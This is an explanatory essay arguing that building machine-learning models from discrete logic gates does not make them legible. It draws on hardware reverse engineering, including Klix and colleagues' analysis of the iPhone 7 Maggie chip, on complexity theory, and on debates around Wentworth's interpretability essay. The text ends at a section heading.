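# Why discrete logic does not guarantee legibility: lessons from hardware reverse engineering

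## Logic gates, netlists and what it means to read a circuit

A digital circuit computes with two values, 0 and 1. Every computer processor is a digital circuit. Recently, some researchers have also trained machine-learning models whose finished form is a digital circuit instead of the long tables of decimal numbers that make up an ordinary neural network. One motive is speed, and another is the hope that people could read such a model, because each component does something simple and exactly defined.

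Hardware reverse engineers start from a finished chip, recover its circuit and try to work out what it computes. They regularly face large collections of components whose individual behaviour is well understood, so their experience is a test of the hope that systems built from discrete logic will be legible. Describing that experience requires some vocabulary.

### From Boolean functions to netlists

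A Boolean function takes a fixed number of binary inputs and returns a binary output. Since each input has only two possible values, a truth table can describe the function completely by listing its output for every combination of inputs. With n inputs the table has 2^n rows, so two inputs need four rows, three need eight, and thirty need about a billion.

A logic gate is a component that computes a fixed Boolean function of a few binary inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR ("exclusive or") gate when exactly one is. There are only sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, so a person can quickly learn all the two-input gates.

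Gates have no memory, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Memory comes from flip-flops, which each store one bit and take a new value at each clock tick. A circuit with flip-flops can count, wait or work through a sequence of steps, because its output depends on its history as well as its present input. This makes the circuit much harder to analyze, since k flip-flops can hold up to 2^k states.

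A netlist is a complete list of a circuit's gates and memory elements and the wires between them. It can be a text file or a graph in which the nodes are gates and the edges are connections, and both forms hold the same information. *Highway to HAL* (2019) describes these forms in presenting HAL, an open-source program for netlist analysis.

Designers rarely write netlists themselves. They write register-transfer-level code (RTL), which describes hardware in terms of multi-bit words, arithmetic and state machines. To add two 32-bit numbers, a designer writes something like `s = a + b`. Synthesis then automatically translates the RTL into an optimized netlist of gates. Synthesis preserves the function, but it can obscure the arithmetic and control structure that the designer had in mind, according to *RTLREX* (2026), a study of how to reverse the process. The function alone also doesn't determine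 the original code, because the same truth table can correspond to an algebraic formula, a list of cases, or several other equivalent descriptions.

Reverse engineers usually have neither the RTL nor the designers' notes. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) describes how analysts open a chip's package with acid, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and reconstruct the netlist from the images. For a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the customer configures after manufacture, analysts only need to decode the configuration file to recover the netlist. *Teaching Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) lists direct access at the factory, bribery and theft as other ways to obtain a netlist. Some analysts are looking for counterfeits or malicious changes to a design, and others want to copy a competitor's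 design.

Reverse engineers typically obtain a flattened netlist, which has no module boundaries, hierarchy or meaningful names. Fyrbiak and colleagues assume that reverse engineering will succeed given enough resources, and they see how much time and money it takes as the open research question. The same question applies to a machine-learning model made of gates.

### Why gates look more readable than weights

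An ordinary neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x1 to xn by weights w1 to wn, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total, giving f(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b). A procedure called gradient descent trains the network by adjusting the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's error on examples. Nobody chooses an individual weight, and a single weight seldom means much, because its effect depends on all the other products in the same sum, and there may be thousands of them.

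Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the units in a trained neural network represent, individually or in combination, and how each stage of the computation feeds the next. Its explanations are usually approximate. For example, a researcher may find that a combination of units responds to pictures of trees, and that this accounts for most of its activity. The remaining activity consists of small values that may be noise or part of the computation that the explanation has missed.

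A logic gate has a few inputs, whereas a neuron in a neural network can have thousands. The gate's output is exactly 0 or 1, and a small truth table describes it completely. Replacing weights with gates should therefore make a network easier to read if the problem is that its components are vague, but whether that is the problem depends on what we mean by reading.

### Four senses of reading a circuit

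Zachary Lipton wrote in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers call models interpretable for diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons, often without defining the word. He also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Legibility in circuits needs a similarly careful definition. Here it means how far a person with a system's full description can follow, decompose, name and predict what it computes. A circuit may allow some of these and not others.

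*Following* a circuit means tracing one particular input through to the output, which takes one table lookup per gate. For a circuit of a million gates this is too tedious for a person, but a simulator can do it immediately and a person can check any step. A neural network's weights allow nearly the same kind of reading, because anyone who has them can compute every intermediate number for a given input, although those numbers are harder to take in.

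*Dividing* a circuit means finding parts to study separately, such as an adder, a counter or a register. Many of these are word-level structures, which are groups of gates or flip-flops that together handle one multi-bit value. A good division lets the reader understand a part once and then ignore its internal details.

*Naming* connects part of a circuit to something in the world, such as a register to the temperature it holds or an output to the valve it opens. The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* illustrates how easily readers overlook this step. It takes a small causal diagram with nodes called "season", "sprinkler" and "rain" and replaces the labels with random strings. The diagram is no longer clear, although its mathematics hasn't changed. On this view, much of the reader's understanding came from the labels, and nothing in the model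 guarantees that a node labelled "tree" tracks trees.

*Predicting* means making reliable claims about how the circuit behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. An engineer may want to know that no input can open the valve while the pressure is too high. Simulating individual cases cannot establish this unless the simulation covers all of them.

None of these implies the others. A proof of formal equivalence shows that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input or input sequence, but it doesn't identify what any part of them does. If the second circuit is as obscure as the first, the reader has learned little about either. An analyst may also correctly recognize a part as an adder and still miss that somebody has tampered with its output for one pair of numbers.

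*SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, divides netlist analysis into four steps: partitioning the "sea of gates", identifying modules, recovering the algorithm, and sensemaking. The list does not include a step for working out what a single gate does.

### A full adder with scrambled names

All four kinds of reading are easiest in a very small circuit. Suppose an analyst finds a circuit of five gates, with three inputs (n1, n3 and n9) and two outputs (u4 and u5). A program has assigned the names at random and shuffled the netlist's lines.

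```
u4 = u8 OR  u2
u7 = n3 XOR n9
u8 = n1 AND u7
u2 = n9 AND n3
u5 = u7 XOR n1
```

Following one input is simple. If n1 and n3 are 1 and n9 is 0, then u7 is 1, u2 is 0, u8 is 1, and the outputs are u4 = 1 and u5 = 0. Three inputs allow only eight cases, so the analyst can work through all of them. The analyst added the last column below.

| n1 | n3 | n9 | u4 | u5 | Number of inputs equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
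| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The pattern is now visible. The output u5 is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and u4 is 1 when at least two of them are. Together they form a two-digit binary number that counts the ones:

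2·u4 + u5 = n1 + n3 + n9

Engineers call this circuit a full adder. It does the work of one column in addition by hand, taking two digits and a carry from the previous column and producing a sum digit (u5) and a new carry (u4).

The table also makes prediction possible, since it covers every input. The circuit can be divided into parts too: u7 and u2 add n3 and n9, u5 and u8 add n1 to the result, and u4 combines the two carries. Naming is harder, even here. Taken alone, the output of u4 is a majority vote among three inputs, which might be redundant sensors, and the output of u5 is a parity check of the sort that detects transmission errors. "Adder" is the right name if the surrounding circuit uses the outputs as digits, but the five gates don't show whether it does.

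Different combinations of gates can compute the same function. The signals u2 and u8 are never both 1, so an XOR gate could replace the OR gate without changing the truth table. An engineer could also build the whole function from nine NAND gates (a NAND gate outputs the opposite of an AND gate). An analyst who searches only for the familiar five-gate pattern would miss both versions, but could identify them immediately from the truth table.

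Random names are not harmless. One reader of the essay on labels objected to its title, arguing that a model with five unlabelled parameters is plainly more interpretable than one with five thousand, and that at a trillion parameters neither kind of model is readable. The full adder is at the small end of that scale, but reading a circuit of its size is still not trivial for people. In *I see an IC*, Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 41 participants as they worked on circuit puzzles with three inputs and two outputs, the same dimensions as the full adder. They describe single gates as easy for people to grasp, but say that the functions that emerge from combining several gates quickly become a major challenge.

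### From one column to thirty-two

To add two 32-bit numbers, a designer can connect thirty-two full adders in a row, so that the carry from each adder enters the next. Each adder uses five gates, so the netlist has 160 gates and fits on a few sheets of paper. The truth table, however, has 2^64 rows, or roughly 18 billion billion, because the two numbers have 64 bits between them. A computer that tested a billion input pairs per second would need about 585 years to test them all. Widening both numbers by one bit would quadruple the time.

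Testing only a sample of inputs cannot guarantee that the circuit is correct. Suppose someone has altered it to add every pair of numbers correctly except one. A billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting that pair.

Nevertheless, the 32-bit adder is not a hard circuit to read, because it is regular. Let a_i and b_i be the digits of the two numbers in column i, c_i the carry coming in, s_i the sum digit and c_(i+1) the carry going out. The eight-row table has already established that

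2·c_(i+1) + s_i = a_i + b_i + c_i

for every column. Column i counts for 2^i, so one multiplies each equation by 2^i and adds up all thirty-two. Every carry between two columns then appears once on each side and cancels. With A and B for the two input numbers, S for the 32-bit output and a first carry of 0, what remains is

S + 2^32·c_32 = A + B

This proves that the circuit adds correctly for all 2^64 input pairs. The proof requires checking eight rows for each of the thirty-two columns, 256 in total, plus a few lines of algebra.

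Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) exploit the same regularity in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*. They search FPGA netlists for chains of the gates that pass on carries, since these chains are a common sign of arithmetic. They then work out which input wire corresponds to which digit from how many digits of the result each one can affect. The lowest digit of an input can affect every digit of the result, because its carry may run through the entire chain, while the highest digit usually affects only one. Once they have an ordering, a solver program checks the candidate against a mathematical model of addition.

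The shortcut works only if the reader can tell where one column ends and the next begins. The example above gave those boundaries in advance. A flattened netlist doesn't mark them, and an optimizing synthesis program may merge the thirty-two columns or make them differ from one another.

### Worst-case hardness

When there is no regularity to exploit, computer scientists describe what to expect from a method by its worst case, meaning the most difficult inputs it could meet. In the puzzles that Walendy and colleagues used, for example, participants had to set three switches so that every light bulb in the circuit came on and no danger sign did. Checking a proposed setting is easy, since one only has to follow it through the gates, but finding one that works may mean trying many, and n switches have 2^n settings. A method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed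 power of the size of the input ("polynomial time"). The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an efficient check can confirm every "yes", and a problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for everything in NP. Deciding whether any input sets a circuit's output to 1 is NP-hard. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an efficient check can confirm every "no". One such problem is whether two circuits agree on all inputs, because a single input on which they differ shows that they do not. Nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm agreement that works in general. This problem is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in coNP. Nobody has found an algorithm for any NP-hard or coNP-hard problem that is efficient on all inputs, though individual circuits may still be easy, as the 32-bit adder was.

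This rests on the unproved assumption that these problems have no efficient algorithms. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of problems that have efficient algorithms. The question was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives as one reason for that belief that an efficient algorithm for satisfiability, one of these problems, would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP.

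In October 2026 OpenAI disproved a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard satisfiability problem requires time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The proof gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, though still far faster than any polynomial, as the bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) shows. This changes nothing for anyone analysing an actual circuit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes everything that fits into the memory of any computer. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that we still don't know whether the solutions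 of NP problems can be *counted* in polynomial time. For a circuit, this would mean counting the inputs that set its output to 1.

### The argument in four premises

The argument against expecting discrete logic to be legible combines an observation about netlists, a record of human effort, mathematical results and a conjecture about training.

1. Knowing every gate does not give the parts or their meaning. A netlist settles what the circuit outputs for any given input. It leaves open where one part ends and another begins, and what any part stands for.

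2. Recovering the parts and their meaning has cost experts months. The netlist of one small chip from an iPhone 7 took Klix and colleagues that long, although they knew the function of each gate in it.

3. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for all circuits. This applies to saying what a circuit does. It also applies to circuit minimization, finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function, which might otherwise seem a promising way of bringing a hidden order to light.

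4. Trained circuits may lack the regularities that help with designed ones. The 32-bit adder consists of thirty-two similar columns because its designer thought in terms of numbers and digits. A logic gate network, a machine-learning model trained by gradient descent whose final form is a circuit of logic gates, has no designer who thought in such terms.

Replacing a model's weights with logic gates removes uncertainty about what each component does, but understanding the model still requires working out what thousands or millions of components do together.

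Rejecting one premise does not require rejecting the others. Better tools could reduce months of work to days or hours without providing a method that succeeds on every circuit. A training procedure that favoured repeated, separable parts could restore the missing regularities without changing the mathematics of the worst case. Someone who only needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour, not an account of what its parts mean, may accept that a netlist comes without names and still find gates useful.

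## What a netlist no longer says: names, words and modules

The claim that a list of gates does not give a circuit's parts or their meaning is easiest to test on a design whose source code is available, because a reader can compare the source with the netlist. Klix and colleagues name seven challenges they met in reading the iPhone chip: the loss of hierarchy, the loss of data types, synthesis optimizations, the missing separation of control from data, dependence on outside data, dependence on the past, and the work of assigning meaning. They attribute all seven to information that synthesis removes, though this explanation fits some better than others.

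### A heater before and after synthesis

Suppose a designer wants to add up temperature readings while a heater is running and to give a warning when the total passes a limit. In simplified RTL, the module (a self-contained block with named inputs and outputs) might contain these lines:

```
if (state == HEATING)  total = total + reading
else                   total = 0
too_hot = (total > LIMIT)
```

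Both `total` and `reading` have eight bits, and the circuit updates `total` at every clock tick. Synthesis turns the code into several dozen gates and flip-flops. Four of these components handle one digit of `total`:

```
n52 = n88 AND n7
n41 = n96 XOR n30
n96 = FLIP-FLOP(n52)
n88 = n41 XOR n17
```

Here n96 is the stored digit, n30 is the matching digit of the reading, and n17 is the carry from the column below. The signal n7 is 1 while the heater runs, so the AND gate resets the digit to 0 when the heater is off. Someone with only the four lines can compute every value correctly and still not know that the circuit has anything to do with heat.

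The word `HEATING` is also lost. Synthesis represents each state as a pattern of bits, which the program often chooses itself. Some names can survive synthesis. Klix and colleagues used names left in the netlists of designs with known source code to check whether their methods had grouped flip-flops correctly. A finished chip contains no names, and no calculation on its gates can recover the word "heater".

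### Modules that no longer have edges

If a building has three rooms, the designer writes the heater module once and uses it three times, so a reader of the RTL needs to study it only once. In the flattened netlist, the gates of all three copies are in one long list.

The copies may not even look alike. Suppose the limits for the three rooms are 127, 100 and 63. An eight-bit number is greater than 127 exactly when its highest digit is 1, so that comparison needs no gates, just a wire. Comparing the total with 100 takes several gates. A number is greater than 63 when either of its two highest digits is 1, so one OR gate is enough. The same line of code has produced three different circuits. Klix and colleagues note that operations that are similar in the source can look vastly different in the netlist, depending on which gates are available, how fast the circuit must be and how much space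 it may occupy.

Optimization also merges logic across modules. Suppose a separate safety module computes `stop = too_hot OR door_open`. In the room with the limit of 63, `too_hot` is an OR of two digits, so the synthesis program can replace both OR gates with a single three-input one. That gate combines logic from the heater and safety modules. No wire carries `too_hot` any more, so even a perfect search of the circuit will not find the warning signal.

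Sometimes synthesis makes copies instead. A control signal such as n7 may have to reach hundreds of flip-flops. Driving them all from one gate is slow, so the program duplicates the gate and each copy drives some of them. An analyst who groups flip-flops by shared control signal would then see one register as two. In the iPhone netlist, which had about 5,000 gates, Klix and colleagues removed 353 gates that repeated another gate's function on the same inputs, and 594 buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged.

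The program can also share one gate among several functions. The gate that produces n41 outputs 1 when a digit of `total` differs from the matching digit of `reading`, which is a step in adding the two numbers. If a self-test module elsewhere compares the same numbers digit by digit, the program will keep only one XOR gate and use it for both the addition and the comparison.

There may be no correct answer to which module a shared or merged gate belongs to, so the problem goes beyond finding the boundaries. An analyst can still divide the netlist in a workable way, which is enough to read it even if the division differs from the designer's. For example, the analyst can count the shared XOR gate twice, once in each part, without losing anything.

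### Words and the order of their bits

A designer who writes `total + reading` is adding two numbers, but the netlist contains only single bits. Klix and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which bits belong together or their order within a word.

Even when an analyst knows that 64 flip-flops hold two 32-bit numbers, there are about 9 × 10^17 ways to divide them into two groups of 32. The bits in a correct group can still be in any of 32! orders, about 2.6 × 10^35. A computer testing a billion orders per second would need about 8 billion billion years to try them all.

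Without knowing the order of a register's bits, an analyst can't read its value even while watching the circuit run. If two of a register's four flip-flops hold 1 and the other two hold 0, its value could be 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 or 12, depending on the order.

In practice nobody tries every possible bit order, because an adder's carry chain reveals the order of its bits. According to Klix and colleagues, the wiring and function of counters and memory blocks also reveal their bit order, but registers and multiplexers (switches that pass on one of several words) show no obvious order of their own. An analyst has to infer it from the components around them.

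In some registers, the bits have no order that an analyst could recover from the gates. If a circuit only ever checks whether two 32-bit codes are equal, shuffling the bits of both codes in the same way changes nothing. All 2.6 × 10^35 orders describe the circuit equally well, and a reader who wants to predict its behaviour can use any of them. The order matters only to someone looking up the code in the manufacturer's documentation. The gates therefore determine the order of a word's bits wherever that order affects the computation, although the analyst still has to work to extract it, but they don't determine what the word means.

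### Control, data and time

In the line `n52 = n88 AND n7`, the signal n88 is data and n7 is control, because n7 determines whether the data gets through. The gate alone doesn't show this, since the inputs of an AND gate are interchangeable. In a multiplier, where AND gates multiply one binary digit by another, both inputs are data. To tell control from data, an analyst has to trace where the signals come from and where they go. Klix and colleagues classed a flip-flop as control if, for example, it fed the select input of a multiplexer, but they describe such signs as clues that often required manual inspection and human intuition.

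Control logic is usually built from finite state machines, circuits that step through a fixed set of states such as "idle", "heating" and "cooling". RTL keeps these machines separate, so someone reading five machines with ten states each has fifty states to study. If synthesis has merged the machines so thoroughly that the reader can't separate them, there are up to 10^5 combinations of states to study.

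Earlier methods for finding state machines relied on each machine's flip-flops and logic forming a separate loop, a set of gates in which a signal can travel from any gate to any other. Klix and colleagues found 55 such loops in the iPhone netlist. Forty-eight of them had three gates or fewer, and one had more than 5,000. That one loop covered nearly the whole chip, so looking for separate loops did not help to find the state machines within it.

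The chip's 1,342 flip-flops could in principle be in 2^1342 states, or about 10^404. Four multiply-add units did almost all of its arithmetic, and each took its inputs from different places at different times. What such a unit computes therefore depends on the moment and on the instructions and data that the rest of the phone has sent.

Synthesis doesn't seem to be the cause here. The heater's RTL doesn't show when the heater will run, and the complete, well-commented source code of a processor doesn't show which programs its owner will install. Dependence on the past and on outside data makes a netlist harder to read, but someone with the designer's files would have the same problem.

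Assigning meaning can also take subject knowledge, beyond what is needed to undo synthesis. Klix and colleagues recovered the iPhone chip's algorithm as a Python script whose outputs matched recordings from the phone, but they still passed it to a signal-processing expert because their own team lacked the knowledge to understand it.

### Wentworth's argument about labels

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, published by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth in 2022, is about models in general and does not discuss hardware. But its scrambled sprinkler diagram is a good description of what happens to a design as it becomes a chip. Wentworth notes that the diagram's mathematics would fit another subject equally well. The season could affect room temperature and exercise, these could affect how well someone sleeps, and sleep could affect the next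 day's work. Since the same model fits both stories, a reader cannot tell from the model alone which one is true.

Wentworth concludes that interpretability is about connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. He suggests that a fair test of logical and causal models would be to remove their labels and try to work out the meanings again. He considers this basically the same problem that researchers face with a neural network, and he thinks nobody is better at solving it for one kind of model than for the other. He even sees it as an advantage that a neural network's nodes have no labels, because nobody then imagines that they already know what the nodes mean.

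Hardware reverse engineers take this test for a living. Their experience supports Wentworth on the main point, since exact knowledge of the gates did not tell Klix and colleagues what the gates were for. But a netlist has lost more than its labels. The heater code can also lose its names and nothing else:

```
if (q7 == K2)  w = w + r
else           w = 0
p = (w > K5)
```

The code no longer mentions a heater, but a reader can still see that it accumulates a value while a condition holds, resets it to zero otherwise, and sets off a signal when the value is above a threshold. A programmer could explain this code to a colleague or find a mistake in it, but could not do either with the four lines of gates. Much of what makes RTL readable is its multi-bit words, operations and modules, which would survive the scrambling that Wentworth describes. The difficulty of reading netlists therefore does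 not measure how much labels matter.

One commenter similarly pointed out that, in neural networks, someone can recognize that part of a system computes a Fourier transform (which splits a signal into frequencies) without knowing what any of the symbols stand for. An analyst can likewise find an adder without knowing what it adds. Wentworth's definition of interpretability covers naming, but not dividing a system into parts or predicting what it will do.

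The sprinkler diagram also loses the labels on its inputs and outputs, which seldom happens in practice. Klix and colleagues knew from leaked circuit-board plans, Apple's patents and the phone's firmware that the chip controlled the vibration motor, and they knew what its pins connected to. An image classifier's inputs and outputs are likewise known, since it takes in pixels and produces named categories. In both cases, the reader has to work out names for the parts in between but can start from either end.

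Six years before Wentworth's essay, Lipton objected to judging models by their type. He considered whether a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and whether each input and parameter has an intuitive explanation. By these criteria, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network, and a simple model with anonymous inputs fails the second test. Lipton also warned that a clear number may have an unclear meaning. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune disorders, since the people most at risk are often the ones who get vaccinated. Like that weight, a gate is exact, but what it contributes depends on everything connected to it.

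### Objections from the discussion

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was the reader who compared five unlabelled parameters with five thousand. He argued that a probabilistic model may need far fewer parts than a neural network to do the same job. He agreed with the essay's main point, and suggested a title along the lines of logical and probabilistic systems can be giant messes too. Someone replied that probabilistic models have this size advantage only when people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn.

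Gates don't obviously have this advantage. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, and multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes about 320 two-input gates in the simplest arrangement, so translating a neural network into gates produces many more parts, though each is simpler. Training a circuit of gates directly may avoid the multiplications, but then the comparison depends on how many gates the circuit needs to do the same job. Having people write everything by hand wouldn't help either. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* that source code containing facts such as "tires are usually black", with all the exceptions for other types of tire and for mud, would be so long and complicated as to be basically inscrutable.

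Another commenter argued that structure matters even without labels. The sprinkler diagram is a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and a system that uses one draws conclusions with a known inference algorithm. Researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was running that algorithm on a large Bayes net, even if they still didn't understand the net itself. Someone who builds the system from a Bayes net knows from the start that it runs this algorithm. The person who replied accepted part of this argument, but added that a Bayes net without its inference algorithm has much the same structure as a neural network, since both are circuits.

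This objection is a good one for Bayes nets, where the constraint comes from the inference algorithm, but it hardly applies to gates, because a netlist has no fixed procedure that operates on its contents. Enough NAND gates can compute any Boolean function, so building a model from gates rules out no computation of a given size and doesn't reveal how the model reaches its answers. Leaving out flip-flops does limit the model, because the circuit then has no memory.

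Tracing a decision is a more modest goal. Darmani, a researcher in program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs), thought that Wentworth's claim did not hold up against actual alternatives. *All of Darmani's Comments + Replies* points to work by Osbert Bastani on replacing complicated models with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Someone asked whether a tree that imitated a large language model would be readable, since its behavior in a new situation would be hard to predict. Darmani answered that being able to trace a decision back through the tree "counts as victory", at least compared with neural networks, and that any large piece of software is open to the same criticism. Ash Gray, another commenter, thought that Darmani's examples showed how a model's components produce its output, while Wentworth was asking what guarantees that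 a component corresponds to the thing its label names.

Tracing works in netlists too, but each step explains less than a step in a decision tree, which tests something the reader recognizes, such as a patient's age. In the 32-bit adder, the highest digit of the sum depends on all 64 input bits and on 126 of the 160 gates. Someone can trace all 126 gates correctly without noticing that the circuit is adding. On the iPhone chip, tracing became very useful to Klix and colleagues after they had grouped the bits into words and put most of them in order. When they followed recorded signals through a simulation of the netlist, they were then following numbers from one operation to the next.

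Alex Khripin, who had trained a neural network to approximate a physical system, valued knowing in advance where a model fails. For example, the user of a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. A commenter objected that such a detector is not interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't track trees. Khripin, in *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, answered that all systems have limits, that a detector which works only in daylight is still usable, and that a trained network's limits are partly hidden in its training data. The green-pixel rule is useful because it is short and everyone knows what a pixel is. A netlist that implemented the same rule would also miss bare trees, but a reader could predict this only after recovering the rule.

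The objection closest to hardware design is that people choose the symbols in hand-built models. DragonGod, a pseudonymous master's student in theoretical computer science, argued that engineers decide which concept each symbol represents and how it connects to the inputs, so these models start with a link to the world that a trained network lacks. Wentworth replied that large human-written programs are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Variables drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and many ordinary bugs are cases of this. He granted that the problem is much worse in a machine-generated system of the same size. DragonGod thought this concession undermined the title of Wentworth's essay.

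Wentworth answered that a fair comparison has to hold the task constant. A logical system can do anything a neural network can, if only because someone could build a neural network inside it, but not if a person has to write the whole structure by hand. To do the same work, the logical system would also have to be learned, and then nobody would have chosen its symbols. A commenter who works on probabilistic programming partly disagreed, citing the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software as large symbolic models of the world that are useful and far more readable than neural networks, even if no one person fully understands them.

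Chip design partly supports both. RTL is hand-written logic on a large scale, and teams of engineers can work with it because they maintain its names and modules and test them against the circuit's behaviour. DragonGod is right about this kind of logic. Klix and colleagues didn't have the names and modules for the iPhone chip, but Apple's engineers had once written them, so there was something to recover. Nobody wrote names or modules for a circuit produced by training.

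## What it took people to read real chips

The second premise, that reading a circuit has taken experts months, rests mainly on evidence from one chip. Klix and colleagues studied that chip because earlier researchers had mostly tested single steps of netlist analysis, often on open-source designs. They wanted to know what the whole analysis takes when nobody can look up the answer.

### The chip in the iPhone 7

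The chip, which Apple calls Maggie, is an FPGA, and Apple ships its configuration file with the phone's firmware. An open-source project had already documented most of the file format, so Klix and colleagues extended that documentation and wrote a program to convert the file into a netlist of 5,046 gates. Most of these were look-up tables, small configurable components that can each compute any function of four inputs. Thirty-six wires lacked a source or a destination, probably because of gaps in the documentation. The team repaired them by hand much later, once they understood the surrounding circuit well enough to see where the wires belonged.

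A single look-up table often does two jobs, such as choosing between two signals and combining the result with a third. The team split these tables into multiplexers and simple gates, and removed duplicates and other leftovers of synthesis. That left 5,496 gates, more than before but simpler. Programs then grouped 3,251 of them into registers, multiplexers and arithmetic units. The analysts placed another 1,319 by hand, for a total of 4,570, or 83%. They understood a smaller share of the chip than this, because the total includes 631 gates that they had identified only as control logic.

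A program ordered the bits within words by passing the known bit order of adders, counters and memory blocks along the wires to neighbouring registers and multiplexers. Where two neighbours implied different orders, the program looked for an order consistent with both. It ordered 605 of the 843 groups of pins (the inputs and outputs of word-level structures), or about 72%. The team had no original design to check these groupings against, only the indirect evidence that the final script's outputs matched the recordings from the phone.

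The state machines in the control logic were so interwoven that the analysts often could not separate them even by hand, so they observed the logic in operation instead of trying to work out everything it could do. They built an adapter that sat between the chip and the phone's circuit board, recorded the signals going in and out while the phone was running, and fed the recordings into a simulation of the netlist. The simulation showed them the state of the circuit at any moment.

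The analysts could now trace the arithmetic by working backwards from each step of the four multiply-add units to find where its inputs had come from. At a multiplexer, the simulation showed which input the circuit had selected. At a register, they looked up the clock tick at which the circuit had last written to it and continued from there. They stopped when they reached a memory block, a communication interface or another multiply-add unit. By recording the sources of the numbers instead of their values, they obtained equations. This manual analysis took many weeks.

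The signal-processing expert who received the resulting script recognized standard filters, safeguards against overflow and a known technique for limiting rounding errors. Together these formed a controller that reads feedback from the phone's vibration motor, estimates how the motor is moving and adjusts the drive signal to produce the desired movement. That movement can make a home button with no moving parts feel as if it clicks.

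Replaying recordings tests only a sample of cases, so it cannot reveal a mode that the phone never entered. This matters more to someone who wants to know whether the circuit ever behaves differently than to someone who wants to copy the algorithm.

### Where the months went

Converting the configuration file was comparatively routine, but analyzing the netlist took months. Klix and colleagues attribute many of those months mainly to the lack of suitable public tools. They had to build their own, including the simulator. Mistakes were also hard to find because each stage depended on the one before, and the team compares parts of the work to "groping in the dark".

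Much of this work does not have to be repeated, because the team published general versions of its tools. The tool most relevant to the weeks of tracing uses *guided symbolic execution*. Ordinary simulation follows particular numbers through a circuit, while symbolic execution follows letters that stand for any number, and so produces formulas. If every signal is a letter, the formulas have to cover every path the control logic might select, and they soon become unmanageable. The guided version takes the values of the control signals from a recording and uses letters only for the data.

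For example, the heater circuit from the previous section contains the line `n52 = n88 AND n7`, where n7 is 1 while the heater runs. If the recording shows that n7 was 1 at a particular tick, the program can simplify the line to `n52 = n88`. It then looks up when each flip-flop behind n88 last changed and repeats the procedure from that tick. Because the heater's total feeds back into itself, the program could keep tracing back for as long as the heater has been running. To prevent this, it gives the stored total a name and stops there. Once the bits are grouped and ordered, an analyst gets something close to "new total = old total + reading".

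With this method, extracting the algorithm from the iPhone chip took a few days instead of several weeks. The comparison somewhat favors the tool, because the team had already extracted the algorithm by hand and knew the circuit well. Someone also has to identify the control signals and obtain a recording before the method can be used.

The second design, an open-source Hilbert transformer, was a better test. Klix and colleagues synthesized this circuit, which shifts the phase of a signal, into a netlist of about 1,000 gates. Their programs assigned more than 90% of the gates to word-level structures, found ten subtractions and seven additions, and put the bits of every group in the correct order. The team turned the recovered functions into a Python script and gave it to an expert who had not been told what the circuit was. The expert identified the circuit's purpose and drew a block diagram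 that largely matched the official one. All this took a few days, although the team describes the manual effort as significant.

The drop from months to days has several causes. The second netlist was a fifth the size of the first, and the team had chosen it because the two were similar. It came with test inputs from its designers, so nobody had to build an adapter or record a phone. The tools were also ready, but it is impossible to tell from the experiment how much time they saved.

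Not every circuit of this size would be as easy. Among the team's test designs, the share of gates outside memory that programs could prove carried out arithmetic ranged from 1% in a small processor called Ibex to 91% in the Hilbert transformer. Signal-processing designs pass whole words through long chains of additions and multiplications, which leave recognizable patterns. Processors use the same registers for many purposes and contain more control logic, and Klix and colleagues still consider separating control logic an unsolved problem.

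### A cipher found in one corner of a chip

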